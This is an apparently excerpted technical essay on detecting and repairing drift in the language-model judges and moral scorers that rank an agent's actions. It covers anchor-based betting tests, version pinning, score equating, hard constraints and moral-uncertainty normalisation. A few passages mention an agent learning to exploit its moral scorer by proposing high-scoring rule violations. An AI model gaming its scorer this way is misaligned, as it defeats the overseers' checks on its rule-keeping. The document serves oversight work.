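*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous test for products that a language model judges. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm when quality appears to fall. The alarm could mean that the product has got worse or that the stronger judge has become stricter.

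To tell these apart, the current judge also rescores anchors that people rated before monitoring began. In the main configuration there are 200 anchors, and the judge rescores one of them, chosen at random, after every five live items. With all scores between 0 and 1, the test uses

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2

and compares it with g₀, its average over all the anchors when monitoring began.

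The comparison works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 unit of wealth, and each rescored anchor multiplies this wealth by

1 + s·(g₀ − g)

where s is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. A second series, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy can expect to gain. A theorem by Ville from 1939 then implies that the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone looks.

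One data set had ratings on five qualities, each monitored in two directions, so there were ten series of bets. Setting each alarm at a wealth of 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10%. To estimate roughly how quickly an alarm is triggered, suppose the judge becomes stricter by a constant 0.25, which lowers g by 0.125. With s = 2, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.25, so the wealth passes 100 after 21 anchors. In Li's simulation of a shift of this size, with random variation added, the median delay was 120 live items, or 24 anchors.

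The human ratings stay fixed, so they cancel when the test for a change compares the average of g with its starting value. A team could therefore monitor a moral scorer even on cases where people disagree. The team would still need the ratings to find out whether the new scores are better.

#### The attribution rule

The live monitor and the anchor test raise alarms separately. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live monitor does, or within W items afterwards (the *guard window*), the conclusion is that the judge changed. If the live monitor raises an alarm and the anchor test still has not done so after W more items, the conclusion is that the product changed.

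When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule is designed to attribute the change to the judge, because the judge that produced the live scores is no longer reliable. Once the team has dealt with the judge, it has to check the product again. Waiting longer delays the finding that the product has changed, but the limit on false alarms about the judge stays at 10%.

#### Results on two real changes

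Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient on nearly every quality, by at most 0.072. The other kept the model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when two marks seemed equally fitting. This lowered the average scores for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23, and most of the average scores for answers by 0.04 to 0.15.

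| Result | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay, new model | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter instructions wrongly blamed on the product, W = 50 | 29 of 120 runs | 5 of 120 runs |
| The same, W = 300 | 10 of 120 runs | None of 120 runs |
| Median delay, stricter instructions | 370 items | 205 items |

The method never attributed the effect of the model change to the product, partly because the live monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new model raised them. The stricter instructions are the harder test, and the guard window made a clear difference in that case.

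The number of anchors mattered even more. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the new model in 4 of 60 runs on each data set. When Li simulated a stricter judge with the same anchor settings, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the answers, because evidence accumulated much faster in the live monitor than in the anchor test.

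#### Repeated tests and false alarms

Many teams use a simpler method. They calculate the average gap between judge and human ratings over a moving window and run a z-test at the 5% level each time a new result arrives. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test, and the overall risk grows as the test is repeated. If the tests were independent, 27 of them would have a 75% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

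| Method | False alarms without a change, answers and summaries | New model detected, answers and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Li's betting test | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% and 67% | 73% and 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |

Li calibrated the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, on streams without a change to limit its false alarms, and it then missed most of the small shifts. The betting test's 97% and the earlier 60 of 60 come from the same set-up. The comparison apparently leaves out runs in which an alarm came before the change, which would explain both the difference between those two figures and why the z-test detected only 73%.

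The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, with the anchors accounting for 20 percentage points. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the real declines in quality. Anchors would often be cheaper for a moral scorer in a blended objective. If the scorer already scores 16 candidates per decision, rescoring one anchor after every five decisions adds 1.25% to the number of calls.

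These results come from one family of models and from short streams in which the change always came at the same point. They do not show how quickly the test would react after months without a change. A team with little traffic could rescore 100 anchors in one batch instead of waiting for 500 decisions. The test needed about 100 anchors to detect the new model on assistant answers.

A reward model normally gives the same input the same score on every run, so one anchor whose score has clearly moved is enough to prove that something has changed. The team needs statistics only to estimate the size of the change.

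### Changes that the anchor average can miss

Li's test uses the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. It can therefore miss a change in the spread of scores that leaves their average the same, though Li did not test this. Suppose half the anchors score 0.35 and half score 0.65, and a new scorer multiplies each score's distance from 0.50 by 1.8. The scores become 0.23 and 0.77. Their average is still 0.50, so the bets gain nothing on average. But every gap between a low and a high anchor has grown by 80%, so a fixed penalty counts for less relative to those gaps.

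Testing high- and low-scoring anchors separately would detect the change, because one group's scores rise by 0.12 and the other's fall by 0.12. These shifts are about as large as those Li's stricter instructions caused. Separate testing would double the number of series of bets, which raises the alarm level from 100 to 200, and would leave each group with only half the anchors. Detecting a shift of a given size would therefore take about 2.3 times as many rescored anchors.

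If the scorer is noisy, anchors that scored high once did so partly by luck and will tend to score lower the next time, while low-scoring anchors will tend to score higher. If the baseline uses the same scores that formed the groups, the test could show a narrower spread when nothing has changed. To avoid this, the team should group anchors by human ratings or average several scores for each anchor.

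Another option is to use probe pairs as anchors and test the difference in score between the two options in each pair. Stretching the scores multiplies this difference, whatever their average. The team should also count how many anchor decisions flip, since an average can hide changes in ranking. When Li replaced the judge, the average verbosity score rose by only 0.072, but the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.46.

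Averaging can also hide a change limited to one subject. In Li's experiments, a live monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline on a single topic, but separate tests for each topic did, at the same cost. Li still pooled the anchors across topics to keep their number manageable, and acknowledges that this makes local changes in the judge harder to detect. For a moral scorer, a sensible compromise would be to use separate anchors for each serious rule and one pooled group for the rest.

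### Scorers that another company hosts

A team that uses another company's scorer may not control when the scorer changes. OpenAI's moderation service scores text and images from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm. The company says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on these scores may need recalibration. It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block content.

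Developers can often avoid unannounced upgrades by *pinning* a version, which means requesting one exact release by name. OpenAI's page for its *omni-moderation* model lists a dated release from September 2024 and a name ending in "latest", which can switch to a newer release. The code examples in the moderation guide use the "latest" name, so a developer who copies them has not pinned the version.

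Google likewise offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and redirects them with every new release, after two weeks' notice by e-mail. It recommends a specific stable model for most products, but says only that stable models usually don't change. The policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is stricter, since each full model name refers to one fixed set of weights. But Anthropic warns that updates to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and the code that samples answers, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

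| Name in the request | What can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, "latest" | The model |
| OpenAI moderation, dated release | Nothing, according to OpenAI, which describes the version as locked |
| Google, "latest" | The model, after two weeks' notice |
| Google, stable model | Usually nothing |
| Anthropic, full model name | The surrounding software, but not the weights |
| Anthropic, short names for some older models | The dated release to which the name refers |

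Pinning therefore makes silent changes less likely, but the team still needs anchors to detect any that occur. Pinning also only postpones replacing the scorer. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another scorer. Teams that use Perspective API have to save its scores for their anchor sets before then.

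A log that records only the scorer's version will miss separate edits to the rest of the formula. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends documenting and versioning thresholds, normalisation schemes, instructions and methods of combining scores together with the reward model, since all of them are part of the reward. For a blended objective, that would mean a single version number covering the scorer, w, every λ, the cut-offs and any saved averages. A log entry would then show if a new scorer was running with penalties that the team had chosen for the old one.

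Liu and colleagues' survey also recommends monitoring score distributions, rejection rates, disagreement between scorers, and answers that receive an unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks. Such answers could reveal that an agent has learned to exploit its moral scorer. The survey does not test how many problems these practices would prevent.

### What each alarm should trigger

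If the anchors' scores have moved, the team should treat the event as a scorer swap, even if the version number is the same. If the scores are steady, the cause is more likely to be in the traffic or the agent, unless the change affects only a subject that the anchors don't cover.

| Observation | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New scorer version in the log | A planned or automatic upgrade | Return to the old version if possible, and run the pre-release tests on the new one |
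| Anchor scores move, same version | A silent update, edited instructions or a fault in reading the scores | Check the team's own instructions and code, then run the pre-release tests |
| Live scores move, anchors steady | Different users, topics or proposed actions | Compare topics, and leave the penalties alone |
| r rises for one rule, anchors steady | More serious cases, or an agent that has learned to propose high-scoring violations | Have people review a sample of the violations |
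| Human checks find more violations than the log | A fault in the violation detector | Test the detector on labelled cases |
| Most actions receive the same score | The scorer no longer separates the options | Stop using it for decisions |

The team should respond to a high stability index for raw scores only by running the comparison with the anchors, not by changing a penalty, because the high index may reflect a harmless offset or a busy month.

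When the anchors show a wider spread, the team may need days to finish its tests while the agent continues to act. During that time, the team can send doubtful decisions to human reviewers. If the anchors suggest a stretch of α, these are the decisions in which the new r lies between 1 and α, because the agent would have kept the rule in all of them under the old scorer. For the first rule in the logging example, a stretch of 1.8 would send about 14% of decisions to reviewers. If the total serves as a training reward, the team should pause training instead, because reinstalling the old scorer would not undo the effects of training with the new one.

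## Restoring the old trade-off or accepting the new one

Once a team knows that a new scorer has changed the effective exchange rate, it has to decide whether to restore the old rate, and the right choice depends on why the rate changed. The old rate was only as good as the scorer and the penalty that produced it, so restoring it is not necessarily the cautious choice.

### Three possible causes

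Retraining or replacing the scorer may change only the scale of its scores. Cleaner labels or longer training can stretch the scores by a factor of 1.8, so that a fixed penalty of 3 equals only 1.67 points on the old scale. In that case, the team should restore the old trade-off, because nobody had a moral reason for weakening the penalty.

The new scorer may instead have correctly learned to give some stakes more weight. Suppose the old training data contained few medical emergencies, and the old scorer rated naming a drug to paramedics only 2 points above staying silent. The new scorer rates it 4 points above, which is enough to outweigh the fixed rule penalty, so the assistant now names the drug. Restoring the old trade-off would undo this improvement.

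The third possibility is that the old penalty was compensating for a fault that the new scorer doesn't have. Suppose the old scorer overrated disclosure by 1 point whenever someone argued for it eloquently. The designer started with a penalty of 2, saw too many disclosures, and raised it to 3. The assistant then disclosed at a true gap of 2 points in the eloquent cases, as intended, but required 3 points in the plain ones. If the new scorer ignores eloquence and the penalty stays at 3, the assistant requires 3 points in every case. The team should go back to a penalty of 2 rather than restore the old behaviour, because that was a compromise nobody would have chosen for its own sake.

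Several causes can act at once, and score statistics alone are not enough to tell them apart. Zhang and Yang could interpret some of the shifts in their study of research judges because they knew which anchor proposals were sound. The old Qwen judge had scored sound proposals too low and the new one was more lenient, while the old Gemma judge had scored flawed proposals too high and the new one was stricter on the anchors. Without independent judgements of the cases, both shifts would have looked like unexplained changes of scale.

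The available repairs preserve different things.

| Repair | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matching | The old mean and spread of the scores | Any real change in how much is at stake overall |
| Quantile matching | The whole old distribution of scores | The same, including changes at the extremes |
| Refitting the penalties | Choices that people approve | The old rate, where people disagree with it |
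| Keeping the old scorer | All the old decisions | All the new scorer's improvements |
| Hard constraint | Obedience to the rule under any scorer | Justified violations |

### Linear matching

The simplest repair converts each new score to the old scale:

m_adj = μ_old + (σ_old/σ_new)·(m_new − μ_new)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each scorer's values on the same anchor set. Suppose the old scorer's values on the anchors have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. A new scorer that multiplies every score by 1.8 and adds 1 then has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 3.6. In the confidentiality case, the conversion gives

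- disclose: 2.0 + (2.0/3.6)·(8.56 − 4.6) = 4.2
- keep the confidence: 2.0 + (2.0/3.6)·(4.96 − 4.6) = 2.2

These are the original scores, so a penalty of 3 again leads the assistant to keep the confidence.

Dividing w by 1.8 would have the same effect as converting the scores when the choice is between two scored options. But it would leave part of the offset in place, so decisions could still differ when a scored option is compared with an unscored default or a cut-off. Converting the scores corrects both the scale and the offset.

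Educational testing has used this formula for about a century so that scores from different forms of a test mean the same thing. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the practice to the Army Alpha, a US military intelligence test from the First World War. Early writers recommended linear matching over regression, and the distinction still matters when replacing a scorer.

The slope of a regression that predicts one score from another is the ratio of their standard deviations multiplied by their correlation. Suppose the two scorers are equally noisy and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Predicting old scores from new ones would shrink the 3.6-point gap in the confidentiality case to 1.6 points instead of 2.0. A penalty of 3 would then be worth 3.75 old points, which makes the assistant too strict. If the team instead predicted new scores from old ones and used that slope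 to convert the penalty, it would set the penalty at 4.32, which is worth only 2.4 old points and makes the assistant too lenient.

Linear matching also has to allow for noise. If the new scorer only adds random errors, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 2.5, matching would needlessly shrink every gap by a fifth. Moses gives a version of the formula that avoids this by multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of that test's *reliability*, the share of its variance that is not error.

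### Quantile matching

Some changes of scale are nonlinear. Doubling a classifier's log-odds, for example, widened the gap in the disputed case about the user's drinking but narrowed it in the overdose case, so no single multiplier can reverse both changes.

*Quantile matching*, which exam boards call equipercentile equating, can correct both. For a new score x, the team finds the share of anchors that the new scorer rates at or below x, then looks up the old score with the same share at or below it:

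m_adj = G⁻¹[F(x)]

where F is the cumulative distribution of the new scores and G that of the old. In the disputed case, a new score of 0.845 has the same rank among the anchors as an old score of 0.70, so the conversion returns 0.70. With enough anchors, it undoes any change that keeps all the cases in order, and both decisions return to what they were. If the two distributions have the same shape, linear matching gives nearly the same result with less data.

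The amount of data matters because the conversion estimates a whole curve. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation study of exam equating, found that an equipercentile method was among the best with at least 500 candidates per form, but other methods did best with 100 or fewer. A team comparing scorers can use fewer cases because both versions score the same anchors, whereas the two forms of an exam usually go to different people. The curve is still hard to estimate at the extremes, which matter because a rule-breaking action often needs an unusually high score to win. A set of 48 anchors has only two or three scores in the top 5%.

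Both kinds of matching assume that the two scorers measure the same thing. Moses lists this first among the requirements for equating, along with high and equal reliability and a conversion that does not depend on which group of test-takers supplied the data. He describes these requirements as aspirations that exam boards rarely meet in full. But exam boards build each version of an exam to the same specification, while a team often retrains a scorer because it wants different judgements. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that an error in the conversion can affect every candidate's score. A faulty conversion of moral scores could likewise affect every decision.

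### How matching fails

#### Anchors that cover a narrow range

A line fitted to cases with similar scores can have almost any slope. If the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the slope is approximately

1/(σ_old·√n)

With 48 anchors whose old scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.07, so a team would estimate a true stretch of 1.8 as between about 1.66 and 1.94. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.29 and the range is 1.22 to 2.38. To preserve a penalty worth 3 old points, the team might then set the new penalty anywhere from 3.7 to 7.1.

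Zhang and Yang encountered this problem with Gemma. The old judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, and a line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of −11.67, so an old score of 4 would have become −1.67. On proposals outside the anchor set, the conversion made the average difference between the two versions more than 13 times as large.

Fitting the line to more representative cases helped for only one of the two model families Zhang and Yang tested. They repeatedly refitted it to 80 random proposals from the pool and checked whether it removed at least two thirds of the average difference on the rest. It did so in 77% of attempts for Qwen and 23% for Gemma.

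#### Cases that change places

An increasing conversion keeps the new scorer's ranking of actions, so it cannot restore an order that retraining has changed. Suppose retraining changes a scorer's weights for preventing harm and preserving trust from 1 and 1 to 1.3 and 0.7, as in the earlier example. An action that scores 4 and −2 on these criteria rises from 2.0 to 3.8, while one that scores 1 and 2 falls from 3.0 to 2.7, so the first action now ranks above the second.

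Zhang and Yang prove that such reversals must occur whenever the new criterion weights are no longer proportional to the old ones and the cases are varied enough. Their results show that quantile matching can then achieve little. When fitted to 40 anchors, it predicted the new Gemma's scores with an average error of 1.33 points, compared with 1.01 for using the old scores unchanged.

#### Gaps that widen for only one kind of harm

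Suppose a new scorer doubles the gap between the scores for disclosing and keeping a confidence when someone may be physically hurt, but leaves it unchanged when the harm is financial or social. Each kind makes up half the cases. The old gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for both kinds, and the penalty is 3.

Across all the cases, the new gaps have a standard deviation of √[(16 + 4)/2] = 3.16, which is 1.58 times the old one. A team that applies one global correction therefore divides every gap by 1.58.

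| | Old scorer | New scorer, uncorrected | New scorer, one global correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when there is physical harm, in old points | 3 | 1.5 | 2.37 |
| Price for other harms, in old points | 3 | 3 | 4.74 |
| Disclosures when there is physical harm | 6.7% | 22.7% | 11.8% |
| Disclosures for other harms | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Disclosures overall | 6.7% | 14.7% | 6.3% |

The correction returns the overall rate of disclosure almost to its old level, but the assistant still discloses more readily than before when there is physical harm and has almost stopped disclosing for other reasons. Consider a user who mentions in confidence that his brother is about to lose his savings to a fraud. If the old gap was 4 points, the assistant warned the brother under the old scorer and would still have warned him under the uncorrected new one. After the correction, the gap is 2.53 and the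 assistant stays silent.

Researchers in educational testing check for this problem by fitting the conversion separately to different groups. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, note that the conversion should by definition be the same for every group but can differ when two tests are not truly equatable. They propose two measures of how far the groups' conversions differ. A team could similarly fit the conversion separately to each topic, and in this example it would find that the correct divisor is 2 for physical harm and 1 for everything else.

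Using these two divisors would restore the old decisions exactly. But we would also expect this pattern if the new scorer had learned that physical harm matters more, and in that case the team may not want the old decisions back.

### Refitting the penalties to approved choices

The team can ask people which option the agent should choose in a set of probe pairs, then look for penalties that produce those choices, instead of making the new scorer imitate the old one. Suppose people have judged five confidentiality cases, and the new scorer gives these gaps in favour of disclosure.

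| Gap in new points | Choice that people approve |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Keep |
| 2.9 | Keep |
| 4.1 | Keep |
| 4.8 | Disclose |
| 6.3 | Disclose |

Any penalty between 4.1 and 4.8 reproduces all five choices. Cases far from break-even do little to narrow the range, since the first and last rows alone would allow any penalty between 1.5 and 6.3. A real data set would contain some contradictions, so the team would choose the penalty that produces the fewest disagreements and check it on held-out cases.

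This method works for all three causes because it doesn't treat the old rate as correct. It also shows when no single penalty will work. For example, if people approve disclosure at a gap of 3 but reject it at 5, the new scorer doesn't order the cases as they do. Sometimes the team can then split the rule. In the example with physical harm, if people wanted exactly the old decisions, the team would need a penalty of 6 for physical harm and 3 for other harms.

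The method that best imitates a new scorer may not be the one that best follows people's judgements. Zhang and Yang compared ways of predicting which proposals the new Qwen judge would put in its top 30% when the budget allowed it to score only some of them. One method matched the judge's own selection best, with an overlap score of up to 0.94 out of 1. A simpler method, which converted old scores with an increasing curve, matched it less well but selected proposals closer to the best available according to human reviewers, with an average shortfall of 0.32 rating points compared with 0.46 for the first method.

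Collecting the judgements takes the most work. Each rule needs its own cases, and convincing break-even cases are hard to write for rules that the agent rarely has reason to break.

### Keeping the old scorer

A team that cannot explain the change, or finds that many cases have changed rank, can keep the old scorer. Zhang and Yang's other response to reordering is to rescore everything with the new judge. This makes past and present scores comparable but does not adjust a fixed penalty to the new scores.

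Keeping the old scorer is only a temporary solution if another company hosts it, and the scorer may become less accurate as the agent changes.

A compromise would be to use the new scorer to pick the best rule-keeping option and the best rule-breaking one, then use the old scorer to choose between them. The penalty would then always be compared with the old scorer's points. The new scorer could still raise the violation rate by finding rule-breaking options that the old one overrates. Nobody appears to have tested this.

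### Making the rule a hard constraint

The team can also take a rule out of the sum. The agent then discards every option that breaks the rule and picks the one with the highest total among the rest. No change in the scorer's spread, offset or calibration can make the agent break the rule, as long as the violation detector works and at least one permitted option remains.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer break the rule when it should. In the overdose case, it would call the paramedics but refuse to name the drug. Philosophers have long made the same objection to absolute moral rules, often using the example of someone who could save their family by lying to a murderer at the door.

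The old scores can be used to estimate how much a ban would lose. Suppose the gaps for one rule are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With a penalty of 3, the agent breaks the rule in about 67 of 1,000 decisions, and those violations are worth 3.88 points on average. After subtracting the penalty, a ban loses 0.88 points per case, or about 59 points per 1,000 decisions. If the standard deviation is 1, the loss is only 0.4 points per 1,000 decisions.

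A hard constraint therefore sacrifices the least for rules that the agent almost never had reason to break. Violations of those rules also rise the most, in proportion, when the scores have a wider spread. But the estimate of what is sacrificed relies on the old scorer's scores for the rare cases, and a single emergency that it scored too low could outweigh the constraint's benefit.

Two hard constraints can also conflict. An assistant that must neither deceive users nor reveal confidences may have no permitted option when a user asks a direct question and even silence would reveal the answer. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Errors in the violation detector also become more serious, because a false alarm now removes a good option instead of subtracting 3 points from its score.

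### Is equal spread a fair common unit?

Linear matching treats one standard deviation of the old scores as equal in value to one standard deviation of the new scores. Philosophers have debated a similar assumption in studying *moral uncertainty*, or how to act when unsure which moral theory is true.

One proposal is to score each option under every moral theory, weight each score by one's degree of belief in that theory, and pick the option with the highest total. This requires a common unit. A utilitarian might measure options in happy lives and a Kantian in the seriousness of broken duties, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the two.

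In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for rescaling theories so that their values all have the same variance across options. They start from a principle of equal say, that theories we believe equally should have equal influence on our decisions.

In an example based on numbers in their paper, one theory gives option A a value of −4 and option B a value of 1, while another gives A 4 and B 1. If we believe both theories equally and add the raw values, A totals 0 and B totals 2, so B wins because the first theory's values are further apart. If we first rescale each theory's values to equal variance, the gap between A and B is the same size in both theories, and the options tie.

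#### The case for variance

An older proposal gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort nearly everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie is 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying and 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Giving both theories the same range would make one lie as bad as that outcome. Under this proposal, she should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even if her confidence in the ban were far below 1%.

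They also give two formal arguments. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence. If we treat the values of n options as coordinates in n-dimensional space, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. Other distance measures lead to equal ranges or equal average deviations from the median, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the straight-line measure is not obviously right.

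The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. It requires a tiny increase in our belief in a theory to improve the expected outcome, by that theory's own standard, by the same amount for every theory. Provably, only equal variance satisfies this condition. If we count only how often the extra belief changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, a different measure of spread must be equal instead.

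#### The objection about which options count

Variance depends on which options we include when we calculate it. Suppose a theory gives everyday options values with a standard deviation of 1 around 0, and emergencies values of +10 or −10. If emergencies make up 1% of the options, the overall standard deviation is 1.41, but at 10% it is 3.30. Including more emergencies would therefore cut the influence of the theory's everyday verdicts by more than half, although the theory has not changed.

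Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider two ways of choosing the options. A *narrow* method rescales the values within each decision. It needs little information, but they show that it can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also prevents any theory from treating one decision as more important than another. Normalising separately within groups of answers during training has the same weakness.

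Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a *broad* method, which covers all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely the person would have thought them before learning anything about the world. These weights never change, so the unit stays fixed. Few people could calculate the weights, but they reply that they are defining which choice is correct, not explaining how to find it.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance normalisation to learning agents and averages the variance over the situations an agent meets under its current policy. The unit of the normalised scores therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, so an agent that learns to avoid emergencies also changes how much its everyday choices count.

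Some researchers do not consider the question settled. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the variance work, says that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense. It also notes that every method with two attractive properties, respecting unanimous preferences and letting no single theory dictate the choice, can be swayed by adding options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore the alternative of treating theories as parties to a negotiation. The published version leaves open whether this works better than maximising expected value with a rule for putting theories on a common scale.

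#### The objection about high stakes

One objection to rescaling theories to give them equal say is that some may imply that more is at stake than others do. On this view, theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so equality is no reason to shrink a theory's values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that rescaling can have different aims. If the aim is to describe how theories really compare, they disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant. They consider it clearly relevant if the aim is to keep an improbable theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision, or to provide a workable scale where no true comparison exists.

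#### Two versions of one scorer

The argument from equal say does not apply to a scorer swap, because only one version is in use at a time and the team does not have to share influence between them. The team wants to know how many new points correspond to one old point. Human-judged stakes can help answer this because they do not depend on either scale. Equal spread is then a hypothesis about the two scorers, and it may be false.

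The objection about high stakes is also stronger here. If a new scorer has learned that emergencies matter more, its scores should be more spread out, and shrinking them would discard what it has learned.

Because the result depends on which options count, the debate supports choosing the anchor set and its mix of cases before the swap and keeping them fixed, much as the broad method keeps its weights fixed. If the team draws new anchors from each month's traffic, a month with many emergencies will change the conversion.

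### Approving the swap as a change of weight

The team can base its choice on people's judgements of cases near break-even. These should include cases where the decision flipped, cases just on either side of the old and new break-even points, and a few that the panel judged when the original penalty was set. The repeated cases show whether the panel's standards have changed.

Panel members see the situation and the two options, in random order. They don't see either scorer's ratings, which option each version would choose, or which cases flipped. If they knew that a scorer had rated disclosure at 8.56, some would defer to the number, and their answers would partly reflect the scorer's influence.

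Each member says which option the agent should take and how serious the stakes are. The team connects these answers with the scores only afterwards. If people still disagree, the team should record the disagreement, because an average would make a contested value judgement look like a measurement.

A vote on the flipped cases alone can mislead. In the example with physical harm, suppose the panel would disclose whenever the old gap was at least 2 points. The flipped cases have old gaps between 1.5 and 3, and the panel would agree with the new scorer in about 58% of them. A team that could only accept or reject the swap would probably accept it. But the panel's answers support a third option, setting the penalty for physical harm at 2 points on the old scale. Since the new scorer doubles those gaps, that penalty becomes 4 on the new scale, while the penalty for other harms stays at 3.

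| Pattern in the panel's answers | Response |
|---|---|
| Break-even at the old stakes for every rule and topic | Match the scores, or rescale all the penalties together |
| Agreement with the new scorer throughout | Accept the new rate |
| A different break-even point for each kind of harm | Split the rule and fit separate penalties |
| Choices that no penalty can reproduce | Keep the old scorer while retraining the new one |
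| No approved violations, even at the highest stakes | Consider a hard constraint |

Any repair changes the system again, so the team has to repeat the pre-release tests on the repaired system, with probe pairs that the team did not use for fitting.

The change record should then show the swap as if someone had edited the penalties by hand. An ordinary record would list a new scorer version with w and λ unchanged, so a reviewer would see nothing to question. If the new scorer stretches scores by a factor of 1.8 and this is not corrected, the record should state that, in points on the old scale, the effective penalty for revealing a confidence falls from 3 to 1.67 and the one for deception falls from 9 to 5. It should also give the evidence for accepting these penalties, the anchor set they are based on, and any conversion applied to the scores.

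Whoever has the authority to change a penalty should approve the scorer swap on the same terms. They need to approve the decision whether it accepts the new rate or restores the old one, because either choice determines how readily the agent breaks its rules. If the total serves as a training reward, they have to approve the decision before training starts.
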